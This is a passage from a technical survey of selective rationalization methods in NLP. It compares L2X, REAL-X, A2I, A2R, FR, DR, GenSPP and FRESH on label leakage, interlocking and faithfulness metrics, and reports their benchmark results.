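L2X reached 96.0% accuracy with a single pixel per image. EVAL-X, given the same pixels, did about as well as always guessing "1", the most common digit. BASE-X also encoded some digits in its selections, choosing few pixels or none for 1s and 7s. The rule for choosing settings made such codes more visible because it favours any method that stays accurate with very few pixels.

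EVAL-X's scores on tiny selections need some caution. An average training image has half of its 784 pixels visible, and the number almost never falls below 350, so an image with one visible pixel is far outside EVAL-X's training data. The score of 11.4% may therefore understate how informative the pixel is. But no evaluator could identify ten digits with 96% accuracy from the value of one pixel, so the conclusion about L2X still holds. REAL-X's own drop of seven points is harder to explain, because its predictor and EVAL-X have the same training objective. Its generator may have learned to exploit errors specific to the predictor it trained with.

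Jethani and colleagues then used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of them showing an enlarged heart. A model that saw the whole image was right 78.0% of the time. L2X's own predictor reached 75.0% and BASE-X's 74.3%, but EVAL-X scored only 54.0% on L2X's selections, 51.7% on BASE-X's and 52.3% on INVASE's, all close to chance. It did best on REAL-X's selections.

Two radiologists also ranked the four methods on 50 of the X-rays by whether the selected areas showed enough to make the diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. Doctors diagnose the condition by comparing the width of the heart with that of the chest, and REAL-X tended to select the heart's edges. The ranking measures plausibility, and a method that selects more of the image may have an advantage. Still, the radiologists' rankings support the same conclusion as the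 EVAL-X results and do not share EVAL-X's weaknesses.

### Random values in place of blanks

Ellinson and colleagues allow the two networks to train together again and change what fills the gaps. Their predictor receives

zᵢ = mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)x̂ᵢ,

where mᵢ is a mask entry between 0 and 1 and x̂ᵢ is the value of the same feature in a randomly chosen row. If the generator hides a temperature of 27 °C, the predictor may receive 12 °C from another day, and nothing marks the number as a replacement. Gradients pass through the mask directly because its entries are fractions. The penalty on the mask starts near zero and grows with the square of the training time, which gives the predictor time to become competent before features start to disappear. This matters a great deal. Averaged over six synthetic datasets, the F1 score for finding the right features was 97.3% with the quadratic schedule and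 82.9% with a linear one.

They state that leakage is impossible if the mask is strictly yes-or-no and each replacement comes from the distribution of the hidden features given the selected ones. The predictor would then receive data with the same distribution as the original. However, their proof treats the set of hidden features as fixed, while a real generator chooses it after seeing the input. Suppose that 60% of the café's days are warm, temperature is independent of the other features, and the generator hides it on warm days only. The predictor then receives:

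- A warm reading on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of days, all of them warm
- A cold reading on the other 64%, of which 40 points are cold days and 24 are warm days with a cold replacement

A warm reading would still identify a warm day with certainty, even though the generator had hidden the temperature. But the predictor cannot recognise a warm day when the random replacement is a cold reading. Leakage therefore lowers the predictor's accuracy under random replacement, whereas hiding the temperature with a blank does not.

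The paper also quantifies how often a system with fixed blanks can leave out a feature that matters. Suppose a feature matters only through which of several ranges it falls in. The networks can then leave it out whenever it falls in the most common range, predict equally well, and incur a smaller penalty. They can therefore miss it at least as often as that range occurs, which is 60% of the time in the café example and 50% for a switch that depends on the sign of a symmetric random number. Ellinson and colleagues describe this as a lower bound on the achievable rate of missed features. Training may not find this solution, and other codes can leave out more.

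In tests by Ellinson and colleagues, INVASE marked the switch as important in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%, close to the theoretical figure of 50%. REAL-X and Hide&Seek both had a median of 100%. In a separate run with slightly correlated features, INVASE marked the switch only 5.9% of the time, so a system can miss it in far more than half of cases. The switch also accounted for nearly all the important features that INVASE missed. When Ellinson and colleagues added it back by hand, the share of important features found rose from 83–90% to more than 99% on all three datasets with a switch.

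The table compares the methods on those datasets. Each cell gives the percentage of important features the method found and the percentage of its selected features that were unimportant, both as medians over 20 runs.

| Method | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Typical run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 99 / 4 | 97 / 3 | 98 / 4 | 5 seconds |
| REAL-X | 98 / 15 | 88 / 9 | 91 / 4 | 76 seconds |
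| INVASE | 90 / 4 | 83 / 1 | 90 / 9 | 79 minutes |
| L2X | 44 / 65 | 53 / 57 | 53 / 47 | 3 seconds |

Hide&Seek's lead is less consistent elsewhere. On strongly correlated credit card data with artificial labels, it had the best F1 on all three tasks with a switch, scoring 71% to 81% against REAL-X's 52% to 66%. On one task without a switch, it scored 67% and INVASE scored 100%. When Ellinson and colleagues added 89 columns of noise to the synthetic data, REAL-X was slightly ahead of Hide&Seek on the first dataset with a switch, and INVASE was well ahead on the third.

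They criticise REAL-X because its predictor must handle every possible subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. The coin tosses make this worse because they select about half of the features, while a good explanation selects only a few. In their experiments, REAL-X lost accuracy quickly as the penalty per selected feature rose. The mismatch would be extreme for text. In a 145-word beer review, coin tosses select an average of 72.5 words, and a 15-word rationale is more than nine standard deviations below that, so the predictor would almost never train on rationales that short. The argument for REAL-X doesn't require a probability of one half, so random masks of varying density would be worth trying.

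Hide&Seek has a different drawback as a rationalizer, which is that it doesn't guarantee the exclusion of unselected features. It counts a feature as important if its mask entry exceeds 0.5, so a feature with an entry of 0.4 is "unimportant", but 40% of its value can still reach the predictor. The experiments cover tables, digits and gene data, but not text. On text, random replacement would mean inserting words from other reviews.

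### Random fragments and the A2I attacker

For text, Liu and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis in 2025. Let T be a pattern, such as a full stop, that is unrelated to the label Y in the data, so that p(Y|T) = p(Y). The predictor trains only on rationales from one generator g, so it learns p(Y|T, g). This can differ from p(Y|T) because labels influence each update of the generator.

They support this account with their experiment on random fragments of smell reviews, where the predictor reached 95% training accuracy and a full-text predictor reached only 58%. But the generator in that experiment minimised only the penalties on length and switches. Labels never influenced it, so it could not have built the kind of correlation that the account describes.

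Memorisation is a simpler explanation, and it fits the drop in accuracy on validation reviews. There were about 30,000 training reviews, and a fragment of some 14 words is nearly always unique, so a neural network can memorise each fragment's label. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on trivial patterns. The 58% may also be too low, because a predictor trained on full texts had never been given such fragments. The experiment shows that a predictor can make worthless selections look informative during training, which could be enough to start the process they describe.

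Their other evidence concerns generators that did train with labels. Their attacker, which selects words to make the predictor give the wrong label, succeeded very often against ordinary RNP. This does not prove that there was a code, because the attacker could also have succeeded by selecting real criticism from a favourable review.

Their remedy, A2I, trains the predictor to answer 50–50 on the attacker's selections. Let P₁ be the share of positive reviews that contain a certain phrase, and P₂ the share of negative ones. If the generator selects the phrase from every positive review that has it, and the attacker from every negative one, the predictor settles on a probability of "positive" equal to

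f = 1 − P₂/(2P₁ + 2P₂).

For praise that appears in 40% of positive and 10% of negative reviews, f is 0.9. For a full stop that appears in every review, f is 0.75. The code therefore still helps the predictor, but real praise helps it more, so training favors switching the generator to praise. In practice, the attacker's success rate fell to about 50%.

A2I improved RNP's rationale F1 in all nine combinations of three beer aspects and three rationale lengths, by between 0.9 and 9.0 points. On hotel reviews, F1 rose from 33.5% to 47.1% for service and by about five points for location and cleanliness. A2I also helped FR, the rationalizer with a shared encoder. With BERT, FR's F1 on appearance rose from 26.4% to 33.6%, which is still low. A2I's gains are consistent in direction, but their size is uncertain. The text results all come from one random seed. On two sets of artificial graphs, where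 Liu and colleagues used five seeds, RNP gained 3.6 and 1.4 points, with standard deviations between 2.5 and 3.8 points.

Liu and colleagues also compared A2I with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that Meta released in 2024. In some tests they showed Llama two examples with rationales, and in others they fine-tuned it on the class labels. The table gives rationale F1 as a percentage, with A2I selecting about 10% of the words.

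| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate | Location | Service | Cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, two examples | 15.7 | 20.6 | 16.4 | 51.6 | 48.3 | 41.1 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 60.2 | 59.8 | 50.4 | 46.8 | 53.3 | 39.9 |
| RNP + A2I | 57.8 | 66.6 | 62.0 | 51.7 | 47.1 | 36.4 |
| FR + A2I | 57.7 | 66.9 | 62.6 | 57.3 | 47.7 | 39.4 |

Llama and the A2I systems each lead on three of the six tasks. Liu and colleagues did not control the length of Llama's rationales, but its precision and recall imply that the fine-tuned version selected roughly 9% to 11% of the words in the beer reviews. The fair comparison for beer is therefore the 10% setting, not the 82.7% that FR with A2I reached on appearance with 20% of the words. Llama also reads the whole review before it answers, so the words it quotes may not be the ones behind its prediction.

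## A2R (2021) and joint training that settles on a poor rationale

Joint training can produce a poor rationale even when the generator isn't using its selection as a code. Suppose that early in training, the generator mostly selects remarks about the palate, although the task is to predict the smell score. Those remarks are real but weak evidence. The predictor learns to use them and is trained on few remarks about smell. If the generator then selects a remark about smell, the prediction gets worse, so training pushes the generator back to remarks about the palate.

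In 2021, Yu and colleagues named this failure interlocking in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*. The generator and the predictor adapt to a poor selection, and neither gains by changing alone. Interlocking can end in degeneration, where the selected text explains nothing, or in a selection that is only second best.

### A game with two stable outcomes

Yu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a text of two sentences, from which the generator selects one. Sentence 1 is the better evidence. The predictor can specialise in either sentence, and both players receive the same payoff, which is the negative of the prediction loss:

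| | Predictor specialises in sentence 1 | Predictor specialises in sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator selects sentence 1 | −1 | −10 |
| Generator selects sentence 2 | −20 | −2 |

The best outcome is −1, with both players on sentence 1. If both are on sentence 2 instead, they receive −2. From there, the payoff falls to −10 if only the generator switches and to −20 if only the predictor does. Both pairings are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by switching alone. To get from −2 to −1, both players would have to switch together.

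With these payoffs, joint training can easily settle on the poor equilibrium. If an untrained generator selects each sentence half of the time, the predictor gets an average payoff of −10.5 by specialising in sentence 1 and −6 by specialising in sentence 2. Specialising in sentence 1 is better only if the generator selects it more than two-thirds of the time. The payoffs are invented, so this threshold applies only to this example.

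### Why the loss is lowest at the corners

The same numbers explain the paper's main theorem. Let π₁ be the probability that the generator selects sentence 1. For a fixed predictor, the expected loss is a weighted average of its losses on the two sentences, which is a straight line in π₁:

- Specialist in sentence 1: 1 · π₁ + 20 · (1 − π₁) = 20 − 19π₁
- Specialist in sentence 2: 10 · π₁ + 2 · (1 − π₁) = 2 + 8π₁

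If the predictor always adapts to the generator, the loss at each π₁ is the lower of the two lines. It rises from 2 at π₁ = 0 to 7.33 at π₁ = 2/3, then falls to 1 at π₁ = 1. Training that starts anywhere below π₁ = 2/3 and moves downhill therefore ends at π₁ = 0, where the generator always selects the worse sentence.

The general proof works the same way. Write L(π, θ) for the loss with selection policy π and predictor parameters θ, and L*(π) for the lowest loss that any predictor can reach with that policy. Take two policies, π′ and π″, and mix them in the proportions β and 1 − β. If θ is the best predictor for the mixture, then

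L*(βπ′ + (1 − β)π″) = βL(π′, θ) + (1 − β)L(π″, θ) ≥ βL*(π′) + (1 − β)L*(π″).

The equality holds because the loss is linear in the selection probabilities. The inequality holds because one predictor shared by both policies cannot achieve a lower loss than two predictors, each trained for one policy. A function with this property is concave, so its minima are at the corners, where the generator selects deterministically, and several corners can be local minima.

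Concavity alone does not create a trap, however, because a straight line is also concave. Suppose that the predictor had unlimited capacity and the generator selected sentence 1 with the same probability in every review. The predictor could then learn to use both sentences perfectly, and the loss would be

L*(π) = π₁H(Y|X₁) + (1 − π₁)H(Y|X₂).

This line slopes down all the way to the better sentence. Training can therefore get trapped only if the predictor can't handle both sentences well or hasn't yet learned to. The second case is common because people don't usually retrain the predictor fully after every change to the generator. Brinner and Zarrieß describe interlocking as the predictor adapting too quickly to an untrained generator's noisy selections, or the reverse.

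### Soft attention has a different problem

A soft-attention model gives its predictor both sentences, with weights α₁ and α₂ that sum to one. Hard selection averages the losses from separate predictions, while attention combines the inputs and makes a single prediction. Yu and colleagues prove that the attention loss is convex in the weights, so that any local minimum is also a global one, under three conditions:

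- For any fixed predictor, the loss curves upwards in the weights with a curvature of at least μ.
- A predictor trained for one set of weights loses at most l/2 times the squared distance when it receives another set.
- μ is at least as large as l.

The second and third conditions limit how much the predictor can specialise, and excessive specialisation causes interlocking. The theorem therefore assumes part of what it needs to show. Yu and colleagues concede that some of the assumptions may be impossible to verify in practice, and they add a proof for predictors with unlimited capacity and word vectors that all point in different directions.

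In that special case, if the weights are the same for every review and neither is zero, a powerful predictor can undo the weighting and recover both sentences. The loss is then H(Y|X₁, X₂) whether α₁ is 0.1 or 0.9, so training does not favour the better sentence. With an ordinary predictor, the loss is usually lowest somewhere between the corners, because both sentences contribute information. In the paper's illustration, the worse sentence gets the larger weight at the minimum.

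The two losses coincide at the corners, where all the weight is on one sentence and both schemes pass the same text to the predictor. Yu and colleagues therefore proposed a compromise, a training objective that lies between the two curves.

### How A2R uses one set of weights twice

A2R, short for "attention-to-rationale", has one generator and two predictors. The generator computes a single set of attention weights. The soft predictor processes the whole text and uses the weights to combine its internal vectors. The hard predictor receives only the parts with the highest weights, such as the highest-weighted sentence of a beer review.

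A further term links the two predictors. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) measures how far apart two probability distributions P and Q are by comparing each with their average, A:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ A) + ½ KL(Q ‖ A), with A = ½(P + Q).

If the soft predictor gives "high" a probability of 0.9 and the hard predictor gives it 0.5, the divergence is about 0.10. If they agree, it is zero. The networks then minimise different losses:

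- Hard predictor: L_hard + λ · JS
- Generator and soft predictor: L_soft + λ · JS

The generator receives no gradient through the hard predictor. It learns from the soft predictor, which has access to every sentence, so a sentence about smell can gain weight before the hard predictor receives it. The JS term discourages the generator from relying on text that the hard predictor does not receive. Only the hard predictor is used after training, so predictions are still guaranteed to be made without the excluded text.

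Yu and colleagues set λ to 1 and found that values from 0.1 to 2 worked reasonably well. They also tried raising λ from 0 to 1 over the first ten epochs, to let the soft predictor find a good selection first, but this gave slightly worse results in almost every setting.

### Experiments that induce interlocking

To test A2R, Yu and colleagues pushed training towards the wrong sentence. In one experiment, they first trained the predictor only on the opening sentence of each beer review, which usually describes appearance. That sentence contains the marked text in just 0.5% of the test reviews for smell and 0.2% for palate. They then added an untrained generator and started joint training.

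In the other experiment, they added a comma or a full stop to the start of each training review, a technique Chang and colleagues used in 2020. The mark matched the label 70%, 75% or 80% of the time. The real evidence can predict the label more accurately than that, so it was still the better rationale. The table gives rationale F1 in per cent.

| Setting | Smell, RNP | Smell, A2R | Palate, RNP | Palate, A2R |
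|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 epochs on first sentences | 61.5 | 69.2 | 5.5 | 45.5 |
| 15 epochs on first sentences | 49.3 | 51.7 | 1.3 | 27.7 |
| 20 epochs on first sentences | 11.0 | 46.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Punctuation, 70% match | 63.4 | 69.0 | 47.3 | 50.1 |
| Punctuation, 75% match | 52.3 | 60.5 | 0.6 | 47.9 |
| Punctuation, 80% match | 3.4 | 53.2 | 0.6 | 43.5 |

A2R moved away from a poor rationale far more often than RNP, but not always completely. After 20 epochs of pretraining on first sentences, it still selected the opening sentence in 41.5% of the smell reviews, compared with 80.5% for RNP. On palate, A2R selected the opening sentence 97% of the time.

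The palate failure is a problem for the theory that attention avoids interlocking. Yu and colleagues repeated that run with λ = 0, so the generator learned from soft attention alone. This version should have escaped interlocking, but its F1 was 2.2% and it chose the opening sentence in 97.3% of the reviews. Yu and colleagues suggest that the predictor's gradients had become too small after so much pretraining. If so, a better-shaped loss is not enough when the predictor has almost stopped learning.

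The punctuation experiment also confirms that a model can stay accurate while selecting a poor rationale. As the match rose from 70% to 80%, RNP's F1 on smell fell by 60 points, while its accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 83.3%.

On ordinary data, the gains were smaller. The table again gives rationale F1.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate | Movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 72.8 | 65.9 | 51.0 | 24.1 |
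| HardKuma | 71.5 | 68.1 | 46.7 | 27.0 |
| Three-player game | 68.2 | 66.7 | 50.3 | 28.0 |
| A2R | 72.9 | 70.0 | 58.0 | 34.9 |

Brinner and Zarrieß credit the three-player game with addressing interlocking, but its scores on smell and palate are within a point of RNP's. Yu and colleagues attribute A2R's lead to interlocking because, for smell and palate, RNP selected remarks about the beer overall in more than 20% of reviews during the first seven epochs of training. For appearance, where they saw no severe interlocking, A2R had no advantage. This pattern fits their explanation, although seven epochs of such selections could also be ordinary slow learning.

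A2R did not consistently keep its lead when Liu and colleagues reimplemented it to select single words instead of whole sentences. It scored 63.2% on smell, against 58.1% for RNP, but 57.4% on palate, against 65.5% for RNP. On hotel reviews, it scored higher than RNP for service and cleanliness and lower for location.

### FR: one encoder for both networks

Liu and colleagues observed that the predictor learns faster than the generator. When they varied the two learning rates in RNP, the rationales were best with the predictor learning at about a fifth of the generator's rate. Tuning the rates by hand takes a lot of work, so their method, FR ("folded rationalization"), makes the two networks share most of their parameters.

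A single recurrent encoder first processes the full review, and a small linear layer turns its output into selection probabilities. The same encoder then processes the rationale alone, and another linear layer predicts the label. Training the shared parameters on full reviews makes it harder for them to adapt only to the current selections. For any given prediction, the second pass still receives only the rationale, so the guarantee of exclusion still holds.

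Liu and colleagues also try to prove that, at the training optimum, FR's predictor gives the same output for any two rationales made up of uninformative words. The proof has a gap because they conclude that two selections must be identical if they lead to the same prediction, but different selections can easily lead to the same prediction.

The experiments are more persuasive. With about 18% of the words selected, FR's F1 on appearance was 82.8%, compared with 72.3% for RNP. After 20 epochs of pretraining on first sentences, FR scored 70.6% on smell and 52.9% on palate, where both RNP and A2R had failed. However, Liu and colleagues copied the RNP and A2R figures from the earlier paper, whose systems selected whole sentences and used a REINFORCE-style gradient. FR selected words and used the Gumbel-softmax, so the shared encoder may not account for all of the improvement.

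### DR: a slower predictor

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates*, kept RNP's two separate networks and changed only how fast the predictor learns. Their method, DR, sets

predictor's learning rate = generator's learning rate × share of words selected.

If the generator learns at a rate of 0.0001 and selects 15% of the words, the predictor learns at 0.000015. The reasoning is that a predictor with only 15% of the text should be slower to draw conclusions.

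They connect this rule with the predictor's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. Suppose the predictor scores a good review 0.9 and a bad one 0.1. If the rationales are a full stop and a comma, whose vectors might be 0.2 apart, the constant must be at least 0.8/0.2 = 4. If they are "really inviting" and "stale cereal", which might be 2 apart, a constant of 0.8/2 = 0.4 is enough. A predictor with a small Lipschitz constant can therefore separate the classes only when the generator supplies text with clearly different meanings.

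In their measurements, the constant grew explosively when the predictor learned faster than the generator and stayed much smaller when the predictor learned more slowly. They also tried limiting the constant directly with spectral normalisation, a standard technique that rescales a layer's weights. This improved the rationales but made the predictions worse. The learning-rate rule is an unproven heuristic, though in their tests every predictor rate below the generator's gave better rationales than equal rates.

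DR's F1 on smell was 77.3%, compared with 64.9% for the DR paper's own version of RNP. DR still scored 76.8% on smell and 61.0% on palate after its predictor had been trained on first sentences for 20 epochs. This is surprising, because a slow predictor should be slow to unlearn a bad start. In the two-sentence game, slowing the predictor would not help, since the generator loses by switching first. Perhaps a predictor trained on opening sentences already responds correctly to some of the praise in other sentences, so a fast generator can find better evidence without doing much worse at first.

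DR also worked with BERT, where its F1 on appearance was 85.0% and FR's was 29.8%.

### DAR and REKD: guidance from another model

A model trained separately from the generator and predictor can provide feedback that does not depend on what the predictor has learned so far. DAR (2023), one of several methods that use the full text in this way, trains an additional predictor on full texts and then keeps it fixed while the other networks train (Ruggeri and Signorelli, 2024, *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*). The generator then has to choose rationales from which the fixed predictor can also recover the label.

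This predictor never adapts to the generator, so it cannot learn to reward a poor selection. The experiment with random review fragments is consistent with this, since the predictor trained on full texts predicted labels far less accurately from the fragments than the one trained on fragments. The fixed predictor may still reward text that merely correlates with the label, because the full texts it learned from contain such correlations.

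REKD, which Dai and Goebel presented in January 2026, uses a stronger rationalizer as a teacher. The smaller student model minimises

w · (its own rationalization loss) + (1 − w) · (its distance from the teacher).

The distance covers both the probability of selecting each feature and the predicted label. Both models' distributions start soft and sharpen as the temperature falls from 5 to 0.1, so the student learns roughly which features matter before it has to copy firm choices. The student's generator therefore gets useful guidance even while the student's predictor is still poor.

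The clearest gain came from a small vision model on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes. With about 15% of each image selected, adding a teacher raised the model's accuracy from 79.7% to 93.6%, compared with 96.8% for the same model given whole images. The standard deviation over ten random seeds fell from 5.4 points to 0.3. The wide variation without a teacher is consistent with some runs settling on poor selections.

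Dai and Goebel did not measure agreement with human rationales, which they consider a misleading standard. They argue that if a hospital's name predicts a cancer diagnosis in biased data, a rationale containing the name is truthful and useful as a warning. This argument is reasonable for judging faithfulness, but, as in the punctuation experiment, accuracy does not reveal whether the student escaped interlocking. A teacher that has settled on a poor selection would also pass it on to the student.

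### A new predictor for every generator

Ruggeri and Signorelli argue that most of these remedies only make interlocking less likely, because the two networks still train together. FRESH had already trained them separately in 2020, using importance scores from another model to choose the text. Ruggeri and Signorelli's system, GenSPP, doesn't need these scores. It starts with a population of random generators, freezes each one and trains a predictor for it from scratch. Generators that allow accurate predictions from short selections are more likely to survive, and GenSPP creates new ones by combining the parameters of existing generators and adding random changes.

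In the two-sentence game, this means comparing −1 with −2 directly. Each generator is evaluated with a predictor that has adapted to it, so there is no longer a penalty for switching first. The search can still miss good generators, but not because the predictor is still adapted to an earlier selection.

Ruggeri and Signorelli tested GenSPP on social media posts in which people had marked the hateful or offensive words. Its rationale F1 was 42.6%, compared with 31.2% for FR and 36.2% for G-RAT. They then pretrained the generators to signal the label through the first word. FR fell to 7.2%, while G-RAT fell only to 34.3% and GenSPP scored 42.8%. GenSPP had an easier test, since only one generator in its starting population had this pretraining. G-RAT's result gives some support to A2R's basic idea, because both systems use a guide that processes the full text with soft attention.

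GenSPP selected 0.75 words per post on average and learned to select nothing from harmless posts. The predictor can then identify a harmless post from its empty rationale. This is a form of label leakage, because the generator has already classified the post. The method is also slow. One run took about 78 minutes, compared with about four for the other systems, even though no post was longer than 30 tokens.

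Ruggeri and Signorelli left out the beer and hotel reviews because they found that the training and test data overlapped, the test sets were small, and a single person had done the annotations. The last objection is weaker for the beer reviews, where two annotators had agreed closely. Overlap should distort accuracy more than rationale F1, since training never uses the human annotations. Still, nearly all the evidence that A2R, FR and DR find better rationales comes from these two collections.

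## FRESH (2020) and the dispute over faithfulness

GenSPP avoids interlocking by training a new predictor for every candidate generator. Four years earlier, *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) had introduced FRESH, which avoids it with much less computation. FRESH fixes the selection first and then trains a single predictor on it, so interlocking cannot occur. No gradient has to pass through the mask, so FRESH needs neither REINFORCE nor the Gumbel-softmax. But the selection also cannot improve in response to the predictor's mistakes.

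Jain and colleagues call these rationales faithful "by construction" because the predictor receives no other text. Their critics accept that the other text is excluded but doubt that this makes a rationale an explanation.

### From importance scores to a new predictor

FRESH works in four steps:

1. A BERT classifier, the support model, trains on full texts and their labels.
2. The support model gives every word an importance score. Jain and colleagues tried gradients and attention. For attention, they used the weight that each word gets from the position BERT predicts from, in the next-to-last layer.
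3. A fixed rule turns the scores into a mask with k words. The top-k rule takes the k highest scores, and the contiguous rule takes the unbroken span of k words with the highest total.
4. A new BERT classifier, the predictor, trains on the extracts alone and receives only extracts at test time.

Suppose the support model gives the invented beer review these attention scores:

| inviting | peach | watery | bread | fresh | ripe | really | any other word |
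|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 | at most 0.02 |

With k = 3, the top-k rule selects "peach", "inviting" and "watery". The contiguous rule selects "bread, really inviting", which has a total of 0.38.

Attention is an unreliable guide to what a model uses, but this does not affect FRESH's guarantee, because the rationale explains the new predictor and the support model only helps find promising words. The guarantee would hold even with random scores, although the predictor would make more mistakes.

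Jain and colleagues also trained a separate network to imitate the masks. This alone did not improve the results, but it let them mix in rationales marked by people, which helped a little on one of the two datasets they tried.

### Accuracy and variation between runs

The five test tasks range from short sentences to long documents:

- SST: positive or negative sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, 17 words on average
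- AGNews: news items on four topics, 30 words
- Evidence Inference: abstracts of clinical trials, 349 words, where the model must infer how a treatment affected an outcome
- Movies: film reviews, 728 words
- MultiRC: reading comprehension passages, 297 words

The table gives macro F1, the average of the per-class F1 scores, in per cent. All the rationalizers use the top-k rule here, and the brackets show the lowest and highest scores across runs.

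| Method | SST (20% of words) | AGNews (20%) | Evidence Inference (10%) | Movies (30%) | MultiRC (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 90 | 94 | 73 | 95 | 68 |
| RNP | 74 (47–84) | 92 (90–92) | 47 (38–53) | 87 (80–91) | 64 (61–65) |
| HardKuma | 59 (58–61) | 72 (19–80) | 50 (38–60) | – | 44 (30–55) |
| FRESH, gradients | 68 (67–70) | 86 (85–86) | 62 (61–64) | 93 (92–94) | 66 (65–67) |
| FRESH, attention | 81 (80–82) | 91 (90–91) | 66 (64–70) | 94 (93–95) | 63 (62–64) |

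FRESH's clearest advantage is reliability. RNP's best run on SST beat every FRESH run, but its worst did no better than guessing. RNP also needed a search over 20 penalty settings, many of which led it to select everything or nothing. FRESH has no such penalties to tune.

How much performance drops when the model reads less text depends on the task. On film reviews, FRESH came within a point of the full-text model. On SST, where 20% of a sentence is only three or four words, it fell 9 points short even with attention scores. Attention scores did 13 points better than gradient scores on SST but 3 points worse on MultiRC, where FRESH with attention scores did slightly worse than RNP. FRESH provides no way to determine in advance which scoring method to use.

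The comparison may also put the older systems at a disadvantage. Jain and colleagues rebuilt them with BERT and trained only its top two layers, and they suspect that blanking out words does particular harm in this setting. They also cut the older systems' selections to k words at test time, so a predictor trained on longer selections received unfamiliar input. The HardKuma average of 72 on AGNews looks odd too, because a few runs ranging from 19 to 80 could hardly average that high.

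### Human readers as predictors

Jain and colleagues then replaced the predictor with people. For each of 100 film reviews and 100 MultiRC passages, three crowdworkers read only the rationale, chose a label and rated how easy the text was to read, from 1 to 5. The accuracy figures use the majority label.

| Rationale | Movies: accuracy | Movies: readability | MultiRC: accuracy | MultiRC: readability |
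|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | 99% | 3.8 | 87% | 4.2 |
| Random span | 84% | 3.8 | 65% | 3.5 |
| Random words | 65% | 2.1 | 58% | 2.4 |
| RNP, span | 88% | 4.2 | 57% | 3.6 |
| RNP, separate words | 84% | 2.9 | 66% | 2.2 |
| FRESH, span | 92% | 3.9 | 69% | 3.7 |
| FRESH, separate words | 87% | 3.6 | 65% | 2.5 |

Readers found unbroken spans easier to read. The film task was a weak test of selection, because a random span covering 30% of the review was enough for 84% accuracy. On MultiRC, FRESH beat a random span by only four passages in 100, which could easily be chance.

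### Measuring faithfulness by deleting text

The ERASER benchmark takes a different approach and measures how a model reacts when someone deletes text. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted label on the full text x. With r for the rationale and x∖r for the text without it, DeYoung and colleagues define

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r).

In the earlier beer example, the full review gave "high" a probability of 0.92, and comprehensiveness was 0.57. If the rationale alone gives 0.88, sufficiency is 0.04. A good rationale has a high comprehensiveness score but a *low* sufficiency score, because sufficiency measures how much the probability drops when the rest of the review is removed.

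Methods such as LIME rank words without selecting a fixed number, so ERASER deletes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averages the drops, including a zero for deleting nothing. For example, drops of 0.02, 0.10, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.60 would give an average of 1.42/6, or about 0.24.

DeYoung and colleagues also scored random rankings for comparison. On FEVER, attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.037 and a sufficiency of 0.122, while random rankings had 0.034 and 0.122. LIME did much better, with 0.212 and 0.014. On the film reviews, attention clearly beat random rankings on both scores.

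They did not report these scores for RNP and similar systems, which they regarded as "inherently faithful". The scores would also be hard to interpret for those systems, because a predictor trained only on extracts may behave oddly on a full text. A classifier trained on full texts may likewise behave oddly on fragments. FRESH's accuracy comparison avoids both problems, since each classifier receives the kind of text it was trained on. However, the new predictor can also benefit from any label leakage in the selection.

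In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested whether a low sufficiency score identifies an informative rationale. They used four language models with 110 to 160 million parameters and human rationales from six datasets. If it does, models should recognise the marked words more easily when the score is low, and training that directs a model's attention to those words should improve its predictions more.

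The scores did not reliably predict either. For BERT, lower scores were associated with larger gains from attention training, but the correlation of −0.49 was based on six data points and was not statistically significant (p = 0.33). The scores also depended heavily on the model. Across the tasks, human rationales had mostly positive scores with BERT and mostly negative scores with ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type.

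Kamp and colleagues also looked at individual texts in one task, detecting arguments on unfamiliar topics. BERT's accuracy was 62 points higher on the tenth of texts with the highest sufficiency scores than on the tenth with the lowest, although high scores should mean poor rationales. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the score measures the influence of the context and rename it "contextual impact".

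Part of that gap follows from how the score is computed. They compute it for the correct label, so a score of 0.8 is possible only if the model gives that label a probability of at least 0.8 on the full text, which makes the prediction correct. A score of −0.8 requires a probability of at most 0.2, which makes the prediction wrong in a two-class task. This problem does not affect the finding that the score fails to predict gains from training. That finding supports using sufficiency to compare explanations of one model, but not as an absolute measure of how informative a rationale is.

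### Can the generator make the decision?

The main objection to rationalizers concerns how the rationale is produced, which no deletion score addresses. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) illustrate the objection with a three-step system in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*. First, an ordinary classifier labels the full text positive or negative. A generator then selects the first word if the label is positive and the first two words if it is negative. Finally, a predictor learns to infer the label from the number of words selected. The system is as accurate as the original classifier, but its rationale doesn't explain why the text was labeled positive or negative.

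This is a form of degeneration, and anyone who looked at the rationales would notice it. In a less obvious version, the generator selects the three most positive words whenever the hidden classifier predicts "positive", and the three most negative words otherwise. The rationales look reasonable, but the hidden classifier still makes the decision. One neural network could learn to imitate the classifier and the selection rule together, and the result would look like any other rationalizer. A complement predictor would not prevent this, because the generator could select all the evidence and still include the first one or two words as a signal.

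Zheng and colleagues conclude that accepting an unexplained rationale is no better than accepting an unexplained prediction. FRESH closely resembles their construction, since it also consists of a full-text classifier, a selection rule and a second classifier. Importantly, though, FRESH's training does not reward the support model for sending the predictor a signal.

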